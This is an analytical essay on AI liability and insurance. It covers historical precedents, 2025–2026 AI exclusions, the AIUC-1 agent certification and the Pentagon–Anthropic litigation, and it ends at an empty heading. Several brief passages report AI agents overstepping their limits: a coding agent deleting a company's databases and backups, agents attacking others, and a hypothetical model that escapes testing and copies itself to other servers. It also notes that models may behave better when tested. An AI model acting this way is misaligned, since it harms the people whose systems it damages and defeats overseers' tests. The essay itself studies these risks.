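When electric lighting reached American buildings in the 1880s, fire insurers had to pay for the fires caused by bad wiring. They sent a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to assess the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory in the city with insurers' money. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

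The laboratory tested products, but safe products can still cause a fire if an electrician installs them badly. In the mid-1890s electricians could choose from several conflicting sets of rules. Insurers, engineers, architects and electricity companies agreed on a single set, the National Electrical Code, in 1897.

Insurers had good reason to do this together. Trout points out that an insurer that pays to make a building safer also protects the building next door, which a competitor may insure. The competitor can also offer the safer customer a lower price without having paid for the work. A shared laboratory spread the cost among the companies that would benefit.

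Insurers could charge more for buildings with untested equipment, or refuse to cover them. Cities wrote the code into their rules, and their inspectors could reject wiring that broke it. Retailers came to prefer products with UL's mark because they didn't want to sell something that might start a fire in a customer's house. A manufacturer that skipped the tests might satisfy one of these groups but would have trouble selling to customers who depended on the others. So testing became normal without a national law requiring UL's approval.

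Shoppers couldn't tell a safe appliance from an unsafe one, just as the firm couldn't tell a safe AI agent from an unsafe one. A mark they trusted largely solved that problem, without their having to understand the tests. UL also had to inspect factories, because a good sample proves little about the next 10,000 toasters. An auditor of a proven alignment method would likewise have to check a model again each time its developer retrained it.

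Electrical faults are unusually easy to test for, because an engineer can overload a wire and watch the insulation burn. Unlike an electrical appliance, an AI model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use, which is one more reason for an auditor to check the developer's training records.

### Nuclear power

Boiler explosions and electrical fires were common, and insurers could afford to pay for most of them. A serious nuclear accident is rare and could cost more than all insurers combined could pay. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance.

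Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the nuclear power industry started. Operators of large plants had to buy as much private insurance as insurers would sell, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped liability at the total of $560 million.

Congress changed the second layer in 1975, so that other operators would eventually pay instead of the government. By 2024 each site carried $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would have to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together the two layers came to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide whether victims received anything beyond that. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The same insurance pays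 even if a supplier was at fault.

The insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover. ANI employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adds a surcharge for those with poor results. According to Trout, its ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports. He also describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had put it at once in 20,000 years. Premiums can overstate the expected risk, because insurers also charge for uncertainty, but a 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

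The inspections did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Afterwards the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, including operators who had done nothing wrong. The operators realised that an accident at any one of them could ruin the rest, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, grade them and share what it learned.

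They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, meaning that its customers own it. NEIL sells only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. When one utility ignored repeated warnings, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Commentators generally regard INPO as a success. But Trout notes that the 1975 law, which made every operator liable for part of another's accident, did not get operators to create it. They did so after a disaster frightened them and once they were paying premiums in advance. They also had a regulator behind them that could take away a plant's licence.

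### The case for a nuclear model, and the price of the cap

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI. Developers of the most capable models would have to insure themselves against events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They alone would be liable for these events, up to a cap, even if no one proved they had been careless.

Like Weil, Trout wants insurers to charge developers for the risk before an accident happens, because he thinks the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate that risk. Insurers would have too few accidents to learn from, so they would need to study how models could fail and inspect the companies that build them. They would probably have to pool their money, as they do for nuclear plants, and could then fund safety research together without competitors benefiting for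 free.

In a later article, Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers. They could lend it engineers and would have some say over one another's risks. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since the subsidiary would have little reason to question what the parent does.

The cap on liability is the most disputed part of Price-Anderson. Critics call it a subsidy because operators pay nothing for the risk of harm above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm beyond the cap. Its operator avoids an expected cost of $1 million a year, which is the size of the subsidy. If the chance is one in a million, the subsidy is only $100,000 a year. Nobody can measure such small chances well enough to settle how large the subsidy is.

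The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, several times what the American scheme could pay. A cap on liability therefore makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is and gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the law set the cap well above a developer's wealth and required insurance, victims could collect more than they can now. Without a cap, he argues, premiums would be high enough to prevent responsible development too. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it would make them develop less.

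The earlier example gives a reason to question that figure. In it, a $1 billion method cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. With liability capped at $200 billion, the method would save the developer exactly $1 billion a year in expected liability, so a developer interested only in money wouldn't care whether it used the method. If the method cost $2 billion, the developer would refuse it, even though it would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm.

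An insurer could get round this by making the method a condition of cover. If cover were compulsory and one pool sold all of it, the developer would have to accept the condition. But the insurers could probably provide only about $20 billion of the $200 billion themselves, so the government would have to guarantee the rest and might want to set the condition itself.

### Plimsoll's ships

Insurance can also reward people for taking risks with other people's lives. In 1873 the British politician Samuel Plimsoll published *Our Seamen*, an attack on shipowners who sent overloaded or rotten ships to sea insured for more than they were worth. The owner of a £5,000 ship insured for £8,000 would gain £3,000 if it sank.

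The underwriters had seen many shipwrecks, and surveyors knew how to inspect a hull. But many underwriters shared the cover on each ship, so each lost only a little when it sank, and fighting a suspicious claim in court could cost more than paying it. Owners who didn't want a survey could still find an insurer.

Shipowners accused Plimsoll of exaggerating, and some sued him for libel. It is hard to know how many owners hoped for a wreck, but his argument didn't depend on their hoping for one, because a fully insured owner had little to lose by loading a few more tons of cargo.

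In 1876 Parliament made a load line compulsory, a mark on the hull that shows how low a ship may safely sit in the water. The law let owners decide where to paint it until 1890, when Parliament required them to follow official rules. A law that required an alignment method but let each developer define it would have the same weakness as the 1876 law.

Trout gives more recent examples of insurance that does little for safety. An American fund for oil spills charges a flat tax on each barrel, so careful companies pay at the same rate as careless ones. Insurers that cover discrimination claims have focused on teaching employers how to avoid being sued.

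### When insurers spread a safety method

Insurers are most likely to make a known method standard under these conditions:

1. Losses are frequent enough to learn from.
2. Inspectors can see whether a customer uses the method.
3. Failures don't all happen at once.
4. Customers need the cover.
5. The law reaches people who go without it.

Boiler insurers learned from frequent losses, whereas nuclear insurers have had to rely mainly on engineering. Insurers covering AI catastrophes would be in a similar position to nuclear insurers. A proven alignment method would help because they would not have to learn what works by paying claims.

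Inspection can change behaviour as well as measure it. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer. An insurer could monitor AI developers this way only if the developers opened their training records.

The third condition determines whether an insurer can survive its mistakes. Suppose it covers 10,000 boilers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of a $5,000 loss. It can expect about ten losses a year, costing $50,000, and will very rarely have more than 20. If all 10,000 boilers instead shared a fault that made them explode together once in a thousand years, the average annual cost would be the same, but the insurer would owe $50 million all at once. Boilers did sometimes explode together, as 36 did at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but a fault there did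 not endanger boilers in Ohio. Copies of an AI model share their faults wherever they run, a problem cyber insurers already face with other software.

Factory owners needed insurance because one explosion could ruin them. A very rich AI developer may prefer to pay for its own accidents, as the railways evidently did with their locomotives. If it does, an insurer can't impose conditions on it.

Plimsoll's ships met the first two conditions, but those weren't enough. The owner also has to bear part of the loss, and the insurer needs a large enough share of the risk to make inspection worthwhile. Hartford had that share because it wrote the whole policy, and it sent its own inspector.

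An insurer's incentives also depend on the type of liability. Trout warns that under negligence, an insurer covering the whole industry might oppose a better safety method, because once one customer adopted it, courts could blame all the others for not using it. The insurer would help careless companies catch up with normal practice, but would have reason to resist improvements to that practice. Strict liability removes that motive, because the insurer pays for an accident whatever other companies do.

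## Insuring AI in 2025 and 2026: exclusions and the AIUC-1 standard

An insurer can require an alignment method only if it is willing to cover AI. In 2025 and 2026, many insurers prepared to stop covering it by drafting exclusions (clauses that remove a type of loss from coverage) for policies that had never mentioned AI. A smaller group began to sell policies that cover AI mistakes, and one start-up linked such a policy to a safety certificate.

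Most cover for AI had been accidental. A general liability policy pays when a business injures a customer or damages someone's property. If the policy doesn't mention AI, it may also pay when a chatbot's bad advice causes the injury. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon thinks more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the 2010s, as Trout recalls, several insurers had already discovered that their ordinary policies exposed them to cyber losses.

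### The new exclusions

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from a general liability policy. The last category includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements.
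- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for finished products and completed work.

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the resulting toxic gas injures the customer. It also falsely tells another customer that a rival shop is a fraud. If the shop's policy contains CG 40 47, the insurer pays for neither the injury nor the defamation, but if it contains CG 40 48 instead, the insurer pays for the injury only.

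All three forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An AI agent built on a language model seems to fit this definition, since it works by writing text and code. But Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering a further exclusion for agents, so insurers may want to settle whether agents are excluded.

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It removes coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from an AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Berkley's definition of AI, quoted in Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*,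 includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions or recommendations, so it could cover a spam filter. Courts may apply the exclusion less broadly, because they tend to read exclusions narrowly and settle doubts in the policyholder's favour.

Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these clauses. AIG, Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms at once, but he runs the AI insurer Testudo, which was about to sell a policy to the customers those insurers would leave without cover. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting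 them.

Customers and their brokers may limit the spread of AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in autumn 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step". It said it would advise clients to switch insurers if theirs did so.

A blanket exclusion does little to spread a proven alignment method. It applies equally to a shop with an aligned chatbot and a shop with a reckless one, so neither can save on premiums by choosing the better product, and *P* in the adoption condition is zero. An exclusion would help only if insurers agreed to lift it for customers who met some requirement. A shop that couldn't risk going without cover would then have a strong reason to buy a chatbot that met the requirement.

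### Cyber policies after the summer's break-ins

Insurers that cover hacking have mostly included AI rather than excluded it. Leading ones now publish clauses confirming that they cover security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. However, a firm with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 of it for an AI claim.

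Cyber insurance may also be useless when a firm's own AI agent does the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Insurers usually write cyber policies with an intruder in mind, and there was none here because the agent had valid credentials.

Cyber insurers stayed in the market after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. At the end of August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that they were mostly clarifying their existing wording. The insurer QBE called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, one for losses that a single AI model caused at many organisations and another for cases where an agent made an expensive decision while working as designed.

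By December, insurers had not widely adopted AI exclusions that would leave a company in Hugging Face's position without cover, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Such a company could probably claim for restoring its data and for lost business. A company in OpenAI's position would have more trouble, because its cyber policy would not automatically cover what it owed the victim, and its policy for professional errors would generally require someone to show that the company itself had done something wrong.

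So when an agent attacks a stranger, the stranger's insurer may pay first. This need not weaken deterrence, because an insurer that has paid a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, and it has more money and patience for a lawsuit than most victims do. If cyber insurers regularly sued AI developers, *D* (damages) would rise.

The incidents also changed what insurers might ask their customers. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests asking whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, what stops agents from reaching data they don't need, what the company forbids its agents to do, and how it finds AI tools that employees use without permission. These are sensible questions about how a business runs its agents, but a business could answer them all well without knowing how the developer trained the model.

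### AIUC-1 and the new AI policies

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to do for AI agents roughly what boiler insurers did for steam engines. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, who TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* says had been chief operating officer of METR.

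AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that companies sell to other businesses. Its more than 50 requirements cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for an international body that monitors the financial system, illustrates some of them with the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The vendor can show that it has restricted the agent to approved tools, limited the size or number of its transactions and logged each use of a tool. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

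To earn a certificate, an agent must go through about 5,000 simulated situations, many of them modelled on real failures. Some test whether the agent can be tricked into ignoring its restrictions, and others test whether it invents facts or leaks private data. AI helps run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check. The audit is annual, with new tests every quarter. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, says it collects the evidence and writes the reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

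In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for tasks such as customer service, became the first company with a policy based on the certificate. The policy covers what the agents do for ElevenLabs' customers, such as giving a caller wrong information. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the test results gave insurers what they needed to offer the cover. The source is a press release about a single customer, but it shows that an insurer can make specific safety tests a condition of an AI policy.

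Other AI policies are on sale, but their limits are low. Munich Re offers up to $50 million to cover errors by AI models. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million per organisation, and its policy covers wrong decisions and misuse of tools by AI agents, according to Beinsure. Testudo offers up to $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*.

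Testudo's policy covers many of the injuries and advertising claims that Verisk's forms exclude. But before its launch the company said it would not yet insure businesses that develop AI models, sell AI products as a service or customise models to build their own systems. It also promised customers no invasive or time-consuming audits. But an insurer that doesn't examine how its customers use AI can't reward the ones that use it safely.

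### Who checks the certifier?

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also decides which auditors may take part. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous. He also cites Zack Korman's argument that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

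The vendor has a good deal of freedom too. It chooses its auditor, and because AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, the vendor also decides which agent to certify and which tools and data count as part of it. Zeltser warns that in some of the categories that depend on judgement, including safety, a vendor can meet requirements with documents alone.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a strong reason to be strict, because the company would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. Suppose AIUC could earn $100,000 a year by certifying and insuring an agent that it ought to fail, and that the agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $10 million claim. If AIUC covers the whole claim, it should expect to pay $200,000 a year, so passing the agent would lose money. But if AIUC keeps only a tenth of the risk and other insurers take the rest, it should expect to pay $20,000 a year, and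 passing the agent is profitable.

So the reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. AIUC says that "leading insurers" offer the ElevenLabs policy, which suggests that they bear at least part of the risk. They might then keep AIUC from being too lenient, since they would lose money if it certified unsafe agents and could stop accepting its certificates. AIUC would also lose its reputation if certified agents failed often.

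Combining these roles isn't necessarily a mistake. The Hartford boiler company combined them too, but it bore the whole of each loss. AIUC has since partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which has more authority and governs a widely used type of security report. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that in October the two organisations announced what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems. The partnership may make the audits more credible, though AIUC still has a financial interest in its insurance business.

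### From certifying agents to training models

If a proven alignment method existed, AIUC could add it to the standard. A vendor would then have to build its agent on a model whose developer had used the method, or lose its certificate and the insurance tied to it. AIUC already thinks assessors should record which version of a model an agent uses, and check the agent again if the vendor changes the model or its safety settings. In principle, asking how the developer trained the model would be a small addition.

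Checking the answer would be harder. An AIUC-1 auditor sees the records of the company that sells the agent, and that company may know very little about how another company trained the underlying model. The model's developer would need its own certificate from someone who had seen its training records.

Even then, the pressure on the developer would be indirect. Suppose the method costs $1 billion a year, as in the earlier examples, and the developer makes $2 billion a year in profit from companies that build agents on its models. If insurers required the method for customers who provide a quarter of that profit, the developer would risk losing $500 million a year and might let those customers go. If those customers provided three-quarters of the profit, it would risk $1.5 billion and would adopt the method. A certificate could have this effect if most large businesses required it, but not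 while it has only a few early customers.

AIUC-1 also certifies a product in use. AIUC reasonably argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular agent is under proper control, because that also depends on the agent's tools, permissions and human supervisors. But certifying the agent doesn't show that the model is aligned. Tight limits on refunds, for example, only keep the agent from giving away much money. The standard also doesn't apply to a research model that no business has bought, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

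An insurer that has promised to pay at most $50 million also has as little reason to worry about a $1 trillion disaster as a developer with few assets does. If spending limits and monitoring prevent most ordinary claims, the insurer is unlikely to demand an expensive alignment method as well.

### When thousands of claims arrive together

AI policies have low limits partly because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 AI policies at $100 a year each, and each policy has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $50,000 loss. If failures are independent, as with the boilers, the insurer can manage the expected ten or so claims a year, costing about $500,000 in total.

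But suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and a single fault, with the same odds, would affect them all. Nobody would claim in most years, but once every thousand years, on average, everybody would, and the insurer would owe $500 million. Saving that much would take 500 years of premiums, even if the insurer had no expenses.

The insurer would also learn very little from experience. It has a 99% chance of seeing no claims in its first ten years, and would still have a 90% chance if the fault were ten times as likely, so ten years without claims would hardly help it tell the two risks apart. If failures were independent, it would notice the higher risk in the first year, because it would receive about 100 claims instead of ten.

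According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He worried about a failure in a widely used model that would lead to thousands of claims at once. If 10,000 businesses each lost $5 million, for example, the total would be $50 billion.

A proven method would help lower the price of such cover but might not make much more of it available. Suppose the method cut the odds of the shared fault to 1 in 10,000 a year. The insurer's average annual cost would fall from $500,000 to $50,000, but the insurer would still owe $500 million if the fault appeared, so it would need access to the same amount of money. It could charge less only if investors provided that money cheaply, and they would have to be very confident in the method to do so.

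Everyone using the same method also creates a risk. Models from different developers may now fail in different ways, but if all the developers adopted one method with an undiscovered flaw, their models could start to fail in the same way. This risk doesn't justify rejecting a method that makes every model much safer, but an insurer would have to allow for it.

### What the largest developers can buy

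Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already have ordinary business insurance, and Trout lists three kinds that might cover harm caused by AI. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built agent gave wrong information or put a bug in a customer's code. General liability insurance might pay if an AI system in a physical product injured someone, and some cyber policies might pay if an agent made a data breach worse. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the harm AI had caused by late 2025, unless insurers added exclusions in large numbers.

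Trout says, however, that existing policies almost certainly exclude disasters such as warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one error, no matter how many people sue over it.

By autumn 2026, according to Lewin-Smith, the largest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from talk of a shortage, but the published limits support his claim. Munich Re's $50 million limit is 0.25% of the $20 billion that Trout used to test whether developers could pay.

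Lower premiums therefore give a large developer almost no reason to adopt an expensive method. If $50 million of cover cost 5% of the limit, the premium would be $2.5 million a year. Even if the insurer waived the premium for developers that used the method, the saving would pay for only 0.25% of a $1 billion method.

Small policies may still be useful. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell them to major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to bear some of it. The examination often includes simulated tests of how frequently the AI makes mistakes. This examination could be worth more to a developer than the cover itself, and its benefit would belong in *S* (sales) in the adoption condition.

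The voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September lets staff report safety problems inside the company. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, thinks that if executives did nothing about such a report, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to protect them from personal lawsuits. Executives would take that risk seriously, but it might also tempt them to discourage written reports.

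### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for AIUC, accepts that insurance can make customers careless (moral hazard). Insurers can counter this by making customers bear part of the loss, inspecting them, charging careful ones less, or refusing to cover those who ignore a safety code. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

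For example, imagine a company with a 2% chance each year of losing $10 million. A $100,000 precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%, saving an expected $150,000. A sensible company would buy the precaution if it were uninsured, but not if it had full insurance at a fixed price. If the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium by $150,000, the company buys it again, but it is no safer than it was without insurance.

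Now suppose the managers believe the danger is only a tenth of what it really is. Without insurance, they think the precaution would save $15,000, so they refuse it. An insurer that knows the real odds offers them $150,000 off the premium for taking it, and they accept. Insurance has made this company safer because its managers underestimated the danger. Trout's core argument is that insurers can improve on the safety a company would choose by itself only when something, such as overconfidence or a race with competitors, has distorted that choice.

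Trout expects insurance to help less with ordinary product faults, because customers often notice them and buy from someone else, and frequent accidents soon correct an overconfident company. When a rare catastrophe would mostly harm strangers, the risk of losing customers puts little pressure on a company, and its managers are more likely to misjudge the danger. His December 2025 article gives the example of a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. About seven months later, OpenAI's test agents did something similar on a smaller scale.

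AIUC's current business is an odd fit for Trout's theory, because AIUC-1 mostly deals with faults in products that businesses buy, where he finds much less room for insurers to improve safety. He thinks insurers can still help there by giving buyers a reliable sign of which products are safe, since an insurer loses money if it vouches for a bad one. That is probably the best argument for AIUC-1, and it depends on AIUC bearing enough of the losses.

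Trout wants governments to make insurance compulsory only for the few largest developers, and only for catastrophes that normal policies exclude. He finds virtually no evidence that ordinary AI accidents need such a rule. He would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, because competing insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business.

Trout thought developers wouldn't buy enough of this insurance voluntarily. If Lewin-Smith is right that they now want billions of dollars of it, the shortage of sellers is a larger obstacle, and a law requiring companies to buy cover doesn't increase the supply. A mutual might increase it, because the developers would provide the money themselves. If five of them each put in $10 billion, an accident at one could cost the others up to $40 billion, so they would have a strong reason to ask whether it was using the proven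 method. But each developer would have to open its training records to an insurer co-owned by its rivals, and might resist doing so.

Trout's employer might benefit from compulsory AI insurance, but Trout finds little reason to require the kind of everyday cover that AI insurers sell now.

### What cyber insurance did and didn't spread

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cybersecurity in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Cyber insurance is useful evidence because, like AI insurance, it covers software that changes quickly and faults that many customers share. Munich Re estimates that the worldwide cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

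Cyber insurers have helped to spread some precautions. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to demand multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Security experts had recommended it for years. Insurers could ask about it on a form, and customers who wanted cover had to install it.

Insurers have been worse at helping companies learn from attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff had studied this with Daniel Woods in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). After a breach, lawyers often take charge of the investigation and try to keep its findings out of court. They may tell the technical investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements. This may leave the company better protected against a lawsuit but not against the next attack, and its insurer loses information that could have helped other customers. Trout cites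 the paper as evidence that insurers have sometimes used legal manoeuvres to help customers escape liability.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes insurers will discover how to make AI safe, because insurers would need to study accidents closely, and the same lawyers would have the same reasons to keep the details secret. It matters less once a proven method exists, because insurers would only have to demand it, as they did with multi-factor authentication.

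But a company can switch on multi-factor authentication in a few weeks, and an insurer can check it cheaply. A method that changes how a developer trains its largest models would probably take longer to adopt and cost more to check. If an insurance form asked only whether the developer used the method, the developer could truthfully answer yes even if it had applied the method carelessly or had not used it on its research models. To rely on the answer, the insurer would have to send someone to inspect the developer's work.

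## Military and intelligence buyers: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces and intelligence agencies could end up running some of the most dangerous AI systems. They rarely buy liability insurance, and the law protects them from most lawsuits, so they would adopt a proven alignment method mainly if they wanted it themselves. The fullest public evidence of what such a buyer wants comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over contract terms and was still in court in November 2026.

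### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin describes the terms in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, had fewer restrictions than the commercial version. By January 2026 users were allowed to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. They were not allowed to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people on their own.

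In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law does not account for what AI can do, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Surveillance seems to have been the harder issue in the last days of the talks. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that the Pentagon wanted to analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to help the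 National Security Agency with classified material collected under foreign surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise to leave the commercial data alone, which the Pentagon refused to give.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of that Friday to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

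Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The government had never applied this designation to an American company. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws, which is why two courts later ruled differently.

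### Two courts and two laws

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she saw no reason to think Anthropic would do either. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and that its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here".

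Anthropic challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court declined to suspend it in April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026) and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. The law behind this designation covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions" (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026) but thought its motives irrelevant.

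The majority worried about reliability. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he also feared a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

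Lin's order makes this evidence look weaker. The refusals she discusses happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement over the operation came from a comment that an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Lin also found that the limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, and that after delivery Anthropic could not see how the military used a model, change the model or shut it down.

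The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates. That worry has some basis, because a military that relies on Claude will want the next version and may not find every hidden refusal in tests. But the Pentagon does test each new Claude model before using it, and Lin saw nothing that explained why those tests would be inadequate.

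Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only acts as hostile or deceptive as the sabotage and malicious tampering listed beside it. Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could call any contractor a security threat for openly enforcing contract terms the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority's reading could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. That reading would also seem to cover the training that keeps a model within its permissions, although the Pentagon would have little reason to object to such training.

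Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. There were no reports of a decision or a settlement by 20 November. That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He said that the company's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allowed.

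### What rival vendors accepted

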